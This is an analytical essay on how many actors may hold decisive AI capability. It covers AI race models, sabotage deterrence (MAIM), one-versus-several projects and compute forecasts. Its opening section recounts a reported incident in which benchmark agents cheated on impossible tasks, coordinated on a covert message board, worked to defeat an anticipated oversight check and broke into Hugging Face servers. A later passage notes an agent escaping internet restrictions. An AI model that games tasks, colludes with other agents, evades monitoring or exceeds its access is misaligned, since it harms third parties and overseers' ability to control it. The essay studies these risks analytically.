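METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of any of these incidents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, intending to isolate them from one another. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to break in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them worked out how to leave messages in a software store that all the agents used. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and posted over 70,000 messages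 and files.

Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They didn't simply submit the answers, because they believed an automatic check would read their records and reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent the following days trying to defeat it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

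On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed it. About eleven hours later, the agents were running their own programs on those servers. Tom's Guide reported 41 cases in which the company's production machines were affected. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

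The agents knew that the attack lay outside their task. METR found one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part, and another that kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting anything. Neither stopped the attack, because it needed only enough willing agents. Similarly, if twenty countries could each cool the planet, one country's caution would not stop the others. Restraint worked better when an agent sought the others' agreement. One agent considered emailing a researcher for access to some data, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the others on the board to consent or veto. METR reports that ethical objections ended the plan.

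### One actor or seven hundred

About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. This high participation rate could have two different causes, so it may be weaker evidence that copies decide alike than it appears.

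So many copies took part in the break-ins partly because they shared parameters, a type of task and a mistaken belief about the check, and partly because they talked to each other. METR found that the share taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent once an agent had confirmed the first break-in. Shared parameters alone can't explain that rise, since the parameters didn't change. The first success attracted other copies, much as Bostrom expects a first private nuclear attack to inspire more.

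METR's counts are also weak evidence that the type of model mattered. METR searched for agents that had used the board, and 122 of the records it obtained came from Sol and 1,074 from the internal model. If Sol supplied about 5 per cent of roughly 700 attackers, about 29 per cent of its agents on the board took part, compared with 62 per cent of the internal model's. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two groups may have had different tasks or amounts of time, but it is consistent with the idea that a mixture of models would be somewhat less prone to act together.

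The 700 agents count as roughly one observation for estimating how often such attacks will happen. Suppose a developer runs ten large experiments a year and a shared flaw leads 700 agents to attack in one of them. Dividing attacks by agents would treat each agent as an independent trial, giving thousands of trials when the developer has only ten. Counting each of the Second World War's 155 pairs of enemies as a separate war would be the same mistake.

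Counting the agents as one actor would understate what they could do, however. METR judged that together they reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They divided the work and shared tools, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Aum Shinrikyo took years to recruit and train a staff of about a hundred for its chemical plant, whereas the agents didn't have to be converted to a cause, and their group had more than fifty members within a few hours of its first message.

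They were not perfectly unified either. They accidentally impersonated one another, overwrote each other's work and argued about it. On 13 July some adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message, which a single actor would not need to do.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of success for the group by running experiments that were likely to make them fail their task or crash. Other agents pressed them to keep their promises. One agent that agreed believed it had already ruined its score by seeing an illegitimate answer, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like a leader who expects to lose office whatever he does, it had almost nothing left to lose, so threatening to shut it down or fail it would have done little to deter it. Operators might deter such behavior more effectively by giving credit to agents that report that their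 task is impossible.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in these findings. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

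OpenAI is also hard to place in a count of actors. It launched the agents and owned the computers, but it did not decide to attack Hugging Face and for a time did not know that the agents had done so. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' unexpected communication to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For that period it makes more sense to count two actors, the company and the group of agents inside it, which means the number of actors rose without any new state, firm or person gaining any capability.

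One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Calling it the last may be too pessimistic, since disclosures continued for months afterwards. But the cases weaken the argument for counting an open-weight model's users instead of its copies. Tom's Guide reports that some OpenAI agents used public wiki pages as message boards. Agents with different owners could in principle find one another on such pages too, so a thousand apparently separate actors might behave like one. METR's evidence comes from one company's agents working on one benchmark, so nobody yet knows how readily agents with different owners and goals would cooperate.

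## Rival AI developers: races, sabotage and one project or several

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Competition could make such lapses more common, because a developer that stops to check its systems gives its rivals time to get ahead. The pressure an extra developer adds depends on what the rivals know about each other and how much they mind losing.

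### A race in which the least careful can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

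Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, even themselves. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

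Adding a team to the race makes every team less careful, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by building something unsafe.

If teams know only their own skill, the less skilled ones take more risks. If they know every team's skill, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1, so a close race is the most dangerous. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two cases.

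| Enmity and skill | What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | Own skill | 33% | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | Everyone's skill | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | Own skill | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 34% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | Everyone's skill | 12% | 17% | 27% | 44% |

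Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster. The exception is the fifth row, where adding a third team lowers it. Only low-skilled teams cut corners in that case, and a low-skilled team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. By ten teams, the general loss of caution outweighs that benefit.

The risk also tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. An exception occurs with two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, where the risk is 78 per cent if teams know only their own skill and 67 per cent if they know everyone's.

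These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured e or μ for real developers. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins and that only the winner's safety matters.

### Luck, laggards and repeated moves

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped both assumptions. In their model of two states, a state that leads by d wins the race with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is how decisive a lead is and e is here the mathematical constant. When m is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners hardly improves a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful.

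This changes the result about information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, knowing the rival's skill makes the race more dangerous only if m is above about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below that, openness makes the race safer because states that are far apart in skill stop competing. They give the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the effects of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

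In another version of the race, the loser's safety matters too, because both states test the technology. Each state therefore benefits less from its own caution. If enmity is at its maximum, neither state knows its skill, and both contribute equally to the danger, safety falls to half of what it would be if only the winner's safety mattered. This version seems closer to AI, where companies keep deploying systems whether or not they are ahead. The model has only two states, so it doesn't test the effect of adding more, but each state would presumably benefit even less from its own caution.

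A weak newcomer may be less dangerous than the table suggests. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard with little capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true of a more capable laggard if the rivals are only moderately hostile.

Some of the danger may also fall on the careless company alone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two companies choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices increase a company's own chance of a setback in which it loses everything. If both companies always play safe, each expects 59 points. A company that switched to unsafe play would get 121.6 points if it avoided a setback, so mutual safety is stable only if a company that is always unsafe has at least a 51.5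 per cent chance of a setback. Mutual unsafe play is stable if that chance is no higher than 92.1 per cent, so either pattern can last between those two values.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more companies. The leader wins the final prize, and companies that tie for the lead split it. Ignoring the smaller profits earned along the way, N safe companies can each expect 1/N of the prize, while a single unsafe company would take it all unless it had a setback. Safety is stable only if the chance of a setback is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 50 per cent with two companies, 67 per cent with three and 90 per cent with ten.

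Developers who can watch one another can also choose to slow down for as long as the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this with a lag between a developer building a system and its rivals finding out. In the model, racing is always an equilibrium. Joint restraint is never an equilibrium if the danger from racing is low enough, and can be sustained however long the lag if the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if rivals would discover cheating quickly. Companies can therefore make restraint easier to sustain by publishing the capabilities of models they haven't yet deployed. Although a company may become reckless if it learns that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to hold back if it can see that the rival is still doing so.

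### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance that the most skilled of n teams leads the next by at least a fifth of the range of skill is 0.8^n, or 64 per cent with two teams, 33 per cent with five and 11 per cent with ten. So a company sincerely following this rule would still pause less often when it had more competitors.

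Yet OpenAI paused some of its work that summer without waiting for anyone else. Its *Path to Astra* and reporting by Axios describe a two-week halt, after the Hugging Face attack, to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies stayed in the race, with Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI beginning to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

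On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

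OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only once it was confident in new safeguards. By 28 September it had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters. Its rivals carried on, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

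These pauses were sacrifices by companies with a lot of money at stake, and a simple race model wouldn't predict them. But most of them followed failures in the companies' own systems. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces investigations and angry customers, so it has a selfish reason to stop, like the players who risk a private setback. None of the pauses depended on a rival pausing too, so they are weak evidence that the companies can restrain themselves together.

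Altman's pledge is better evidence, because he was responding to a competitor's offer. But allowing inspection is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and the pledge doesn't cover pace. Evaluators could still make a later agreement on pace possible by detecting cheating sooner. The voluntary accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September also deals with internal controls and outside auditors, and sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI.

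### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would disable a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining a decisive capability. Each state, expecting this, would hold back from a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

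"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a state might escalate its attacks on a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack the software, power or cooling of its data centres. Missile strikes would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Putting a data centre underground would protect it from missiles, but the paper estimates that it would take three to five times as long to build. The paper recommends remote sites, so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

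Most of the debate is about the United States and China. With more states, each would prefer that another bear the burden of striking. Suppose each of N rivals gains 2 if a dangerous project is stopped, and any rival that strikes loses 1. A single rival would strike. With several, each is indifferent between striking and holding back when the chance that nobody else will strike is one half. If each holds back with probability q, then q^(N − 1) = 1/2, and the chance that they all hold back is q^N.

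But more watchers also make a mistaken strike more likely, because any one of them can launch it. The table assumes that each state has one project and a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly attacking any given rival's project.

| | 2 projects | 3 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects watched, summed over all states | 2 | 6 | 90 |
| Chance that nobody stops a dangerous project | 0% | 25% | 46% |
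| Annual chance of at least one mistaken strike | 2.0% | 5.9% | 60% |

More states can therefore mean both more dangerous projects that nobody stops and more attacks on harmless ones. The number of states matters more here than the number of projects. If the ten projects were divided equally between two countries, each government would watch the other's five and could not rely on a third state to stop a dangerous one. The annual risk of a mistaken strike would be 9.6 per cent.

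A state can also sabotage rivals' AI projects without having one of its own. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it has little hope of competing. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. If Russia were also 60 per cent likely to act, and decided independently, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one of them acted, and the overall chance would rise to about 35 per cent. But each might wait for the other to act, and the United States might be less willing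 to back down to two attackers.

Critics object that a state may not be able to tell who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason not to race, no matter who would carry it out. That answers the objection for a state deciding whether to race, but not for a government that has just lost a data centre and wants to know whom to blame. With two rivals the culprit is fairly obvious, but with ten, one of them could sabotage a project and let two others fight about it. Secrecy also makes sabotage less risky for the attacker, so states would be less likely to leave it to others, and mistaken strikes would be more common.

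### Would the threat work?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage can probably do no more than delay a project. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay's author also took part in war games in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other's projects, and says the attacks never halted AI development. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that thinks its survival depends on superintelligence will accept the delay and continue.

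Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or races and is attacked. If that is the only loss it faces, racing is the better choice, because it at least might succeed. To deter racing, the threat therefore has to include something worse, which means escalating towards war.

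Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful without stopping the race. It could steer a state away from the riskiest method, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. It would also make the state spend money on protecting its data centres. They also think rivals would attack such projects anyway, so agreeing on the steps in advance is safer than improvising. I have no good answer to that last point when there are two powers, but it is a weaker defence of MAIM when there are ten, because all of them would have to understand the same signals.

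A threat also needs a line that the other side knows not to cross. MIRI objects that fully automated research is too late a line, and that a developer can approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that a state needs inspections to know when to threaten and needs threats to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to take months or years, long enough for spies to notice. They add that vague threats can work too, since no country has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

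A private company can fear losing a data centre worth billions, but it has no commercial reason to count most of the harm that the upper steps of the ladder would do to its country. Its own government would have to restrain it. MIRI worries that the government might instead leave its companies alone for fear of spoiling its only chance of winning. If a country has several AI companies, a foreign state may also be unable to show that it has attacked only the reckless one.

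Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on withstanding whatever effects advanced AI has, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Resilience works even against attackers nobody thought to monitor.

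### One project or several

A country could reduce racing among its own companies by merging them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organization Forethought tentatively concluded that this would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It also warned that a single Western project might intensify the race with China.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how having fewer teams could increase the risk of disaster. When no team knows its skill, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so going from six teams to two lowers the risk only if enmity less than triples. With μ = 1, six companies with an enmity of 0.3 have a 44 per cent risk of disaster, and two national projects with an enmity of 1 have a 50 per cent risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects more directly to a government project aimed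 at dominance, arguing that satellites would easily spot it and China would have every reason to attack it.

With fewer projects, thieves also have fewer places to steal from. If each of five developers had a 10 per cent chance of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 per cent. A single project would be safer in this respect if its chance of theft was below 41 per cent. It would be a more valuable target, but a government could guard it better.

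How the number of projects affects the risk of accidents depends on whether good AI systems can contain bad ones. Suppose each project independently has a 20 per cent chance of building in a dangerous fault without noticing.

| What causes a catastrophe | 1 project | 3 projects | 5 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any faulty system | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| Faults in most of the systems | 20% | 10% | 6% |

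Supporters of several projects have in mind cases where one well-behaved AI is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Systems of unrelated design are less likely to collude, so people could use one to check another. If two superintelligences of similar strength came into conflict, human help might decide which of them won. For an engineered pandemic, it is more realistic to assume that one misbehaving AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, since a well-behaved AI might notice too late. The number of projects would matter less if their AIs shared faults, because they would be more likely to fail together. Rival companies already use the same contractors and similar training methods, which could produce such faults.

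A single project looks most dangerous when the risk is a seizure of power. Its leaders, or the officials above them, could use its systems against their own country with no comparable AI to oppose them. Someone could also secretly train the systems to obey one person, and outsiders would have no rival product to compare them with. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence itself threatens liberal democracy and raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control. Having several projects doesn't guarantee safety from a coup if one gets far enough ahead of the others.

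MIRI's 2025 governance agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares a national project, light regulation and a standoff based on sabotage, and prefers an international ability to halt dangerous development to all three. *Refining MAIM* suggests that the line for such a halt could be the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily than research. Someone would still have to enforce the halt, and the essay opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries in a halt agreement should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates it.

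## Forecasts of how many actors will hold decisive AI capability

A halt to AI development, or a standoff based on sabotage, would be easier to maintain among three developers than among thirty. How many there will be depends on what counts as capable. More actors pass a fixed threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, every year as costs fall. Decisive AI capability would let its holder defeat or disarm rivals that lack it, so the threshold for it rises as rivals improve. The number of actors near the leader could stay small or shrink even as thousands pass any fixed threshold.

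The fixed count matters most for groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which need only enough capability to kill, while the relative count matters more for races and first strikes.

### Models above a fixed amount of computing

There is no agreed scale of dangerous capability, so forecasters usually count models by training compute, the number of arithmetical operations it takes to train them. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed this and higher thresholds by the end of 2028. They worked in four steps:

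1. They projected the world's total computing for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4) and the recent historical rate (6.3).
2. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, in which each size class received about ten times as much computing as the class of models a tenth as large.
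4. They ran the calculation a thousand times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

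Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, used a different method and reached a similar forecast. It projected about 30 models over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

Kumar and Manning's forecast looked sound while there was enough data to check it. An Epoch AI list that runs to about mid-2025 has 33 models over 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that might be, which fits the forecast's median of 45 for the end of that year. Since then, companies have disclosed too little to continue the comparison. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the highest threshold in the table. It is unknown whether two models have passed that threshold since. Growth may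 also have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were getting poor returns from ever larger training runs.

The number of models also overstates the number of actors. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Seven developers were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from about 60 developers, though the number would probably be lower because the leading companies keep releasing new models.

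The count is too low in another respect, because it leaves out capable models trained with less compute than the thresholds. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the lowest threshold. The model still scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Less than six months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 with an estimated 11 times as much compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, a regulator who relied on compute would have overlooked a developer close behind the leaders.

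### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less computing. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that the computing needed to reach a set level of image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the requirement halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 13 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall per year (1.9 to 4.8). In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly fall was about fourfold. All these figures predate AI systems that do a large part of the research themselves, so the current rate could be higher.

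Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion today. Small differences in the annual rate compound into very different prices:

| Annual fall in cost | After one year | After three years | Time to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | $526 million | $146 million | 10.8 years |
| 3-fold | $333 million | $37 million | 6.3 years |
| 4.8-fold | $208 million | $9 million | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold | $100 million | $1 million | 3 years |

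Cheaper chips add to the effect of better algorithms, so the total cost falls faster than the computing requirement.

By Sotos's counts of rich people and families, roughly twelve times as many could afford a capability if its price fell from $10 billion to $1 billion. That fall would take about two years if the price dropped threefold a year, and about three and a half if it dropped 1.9-fold a year. Few of these people would want to train a model, and a buyer also needs chips and engineers. The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s went wrong partly because most states that could build a bomb never tried.

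Once somebody publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. Running an open model can also be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that an attempt on one of its simulated company networks cost about $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though Claude got further. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

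So far, this access hasn't led to an obvious rise in harm. Polls in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But a poll of the general public would miss a rare attack on a power company.

### Who is close to the leader

For the relative test, Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, with 90 per cent intervals spanning 6 to 35. The median hardly changes between 2025 and 2028, but their method largely assumes, rather than predicts, that the leading group will stay the same size.

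Let s be the largest run's share of all the computing that goes into training released models in a year. About 90 per cent of that computing goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is 39 per cent of the largest, so their number is roughly

0.9/(0.39s), or 2.3/s.

Kumar and Manning draw s, the leader's share, from a range of about 5 to 50 per cent, centred near 16 per cent, and use the same range for every year from 2025. The formula gives 14 models at 16 per cent, but only seven if the leader's share doubles to 32 per cent. The forecast depends on whether one developer comes to far outspend the others, and that can't be determined from the historical pattern.

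Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 has 11 models with training runs near the size of the largest. Its aggressive scenario has 56, and its conservative scenario has three because it assumes that only one or two developers keep paying for the biggest clusters. In March 2025, Epoch also asked 13 of its own staff how many such models there would be in 2027, and their average roughly matched the trend behind the median scenario. This seems to be the closest thing to an expert survey on the size of the leading group. Nobody appears to have published a larger survey, or a forecasting question, on how many states or firms will hold a decisive capability.

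Staying near the frontier has become more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of capability has become cheaper. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A rival spending $1 billion a year would have spent more than twice as much as Anthropic in 2023, but only about a fortieth as much at the 2026 rate.

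The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show how much the count depends on where one draws the line.

| Model | Developer | Country | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | US | 159.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | US | 156.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | US | 156.2 | 3.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | US | 155.1 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | China | 151.6 | 7.8 |
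| Qwen 3.6 Max | Alibaba | China | 150.2 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | China | 149.9 | 9.4 |

This group has four firms in one country with a cut-off of five points, and seven firms in two countries with a cut-off of ten. The margins of error are about as wide as the gaps between scores, so the order is uncertain. By September, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that the two companies set the pace for an industry in which hundreds of start-ups have raised at least $100 million.

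Ownership of the hardware is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, owned over two-thirds of the world's AI computing in April 2026. It projects that a single $500 billion American project will draw more than 9 gigawatts of power by 2029, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Many developers rent computing from the hyperscalers, so a few suppliers could stop several developers from competing at once.

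### What a lag of four months is worth

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how soon a capability held by only a few companies becomes available to everyone else. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. The lag had been three months in October 2025.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks.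 In 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026.

These results don't show a clear trend, because the general lag has grown a little while the cyber lag may have shrunk. A short lag can also coexist with a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made an unusually large jump in April, so even a short lag could leave a gap that size. The UK institute warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat that jump as quickly. Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer than the lag between releases.

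The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If AI research sped up tenfold for everybody and open models stayed four months behind, they would trail by as much progress as now takes 40 months, which is roughly the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to July 2026.

The gap would grow if only the leader sped up. Suppose it starts four months ahead and then works k times as fast as a follower that continues at today's pace. After t months, its lead in months of today's progress is

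4 + (k − 1)t.

If k is 3, the lead reaches 16 months after half a year. A follower can shorten this lead by copying, but only as fast as the leader's methods or models become available.

### One superintelligent system or several

Few forecasts give explicit probabilities, and most depend on how fast AI improves. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if an AI went from about human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, one project would probably complete the transition before any other began it. He thought several projects could go through the transition at the same time if it took years or decades, and that either outcome was possible at speeds in between.

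A simple timing rule shows why speed matters so much. Suppose the leading system needs A months to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the runner-up. The runner-up reaches the same level L months later and then needs D months to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

A < L + D.

Suppose the leader's rivals are four months behind and then need two months to prepare a defence, and that A, the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twelve months. The attack then succeeds half the time. If a crowded field cut the lag to one month, the attack would succeed a quarter of the time. But if AI made both attack and defence ten times quicker to prepare and the lag stayed at four months, the leader would always be ready first.

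Those figures estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, which is higher than the chance that one happens. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead might prefer defending itself to attacking, because another system could strike while it was still preparing its attack. The leader's operators might also fear nuclear retaliation by the runner-up's government.

Several AI systems could also merge without conflict. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American and a Chinese superintelligence agree to build a common successor. If AI systems could make such agreements binding, a world that began with several of them might end up with a single actor, and its safety would depend on that actor's goals. The scenario is a story and doesn't estimate how likely this is, but it shows why the initial number of systems is a poor guide to the later number of independent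 decision-makers.

### What could change the number

Preventing the theft of model weights limits the number of actors with decisive AI capability, since a thief who copies the weights avoids the whole cost of training. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this is hard to reconcile with a standoff in which governments deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt a project.

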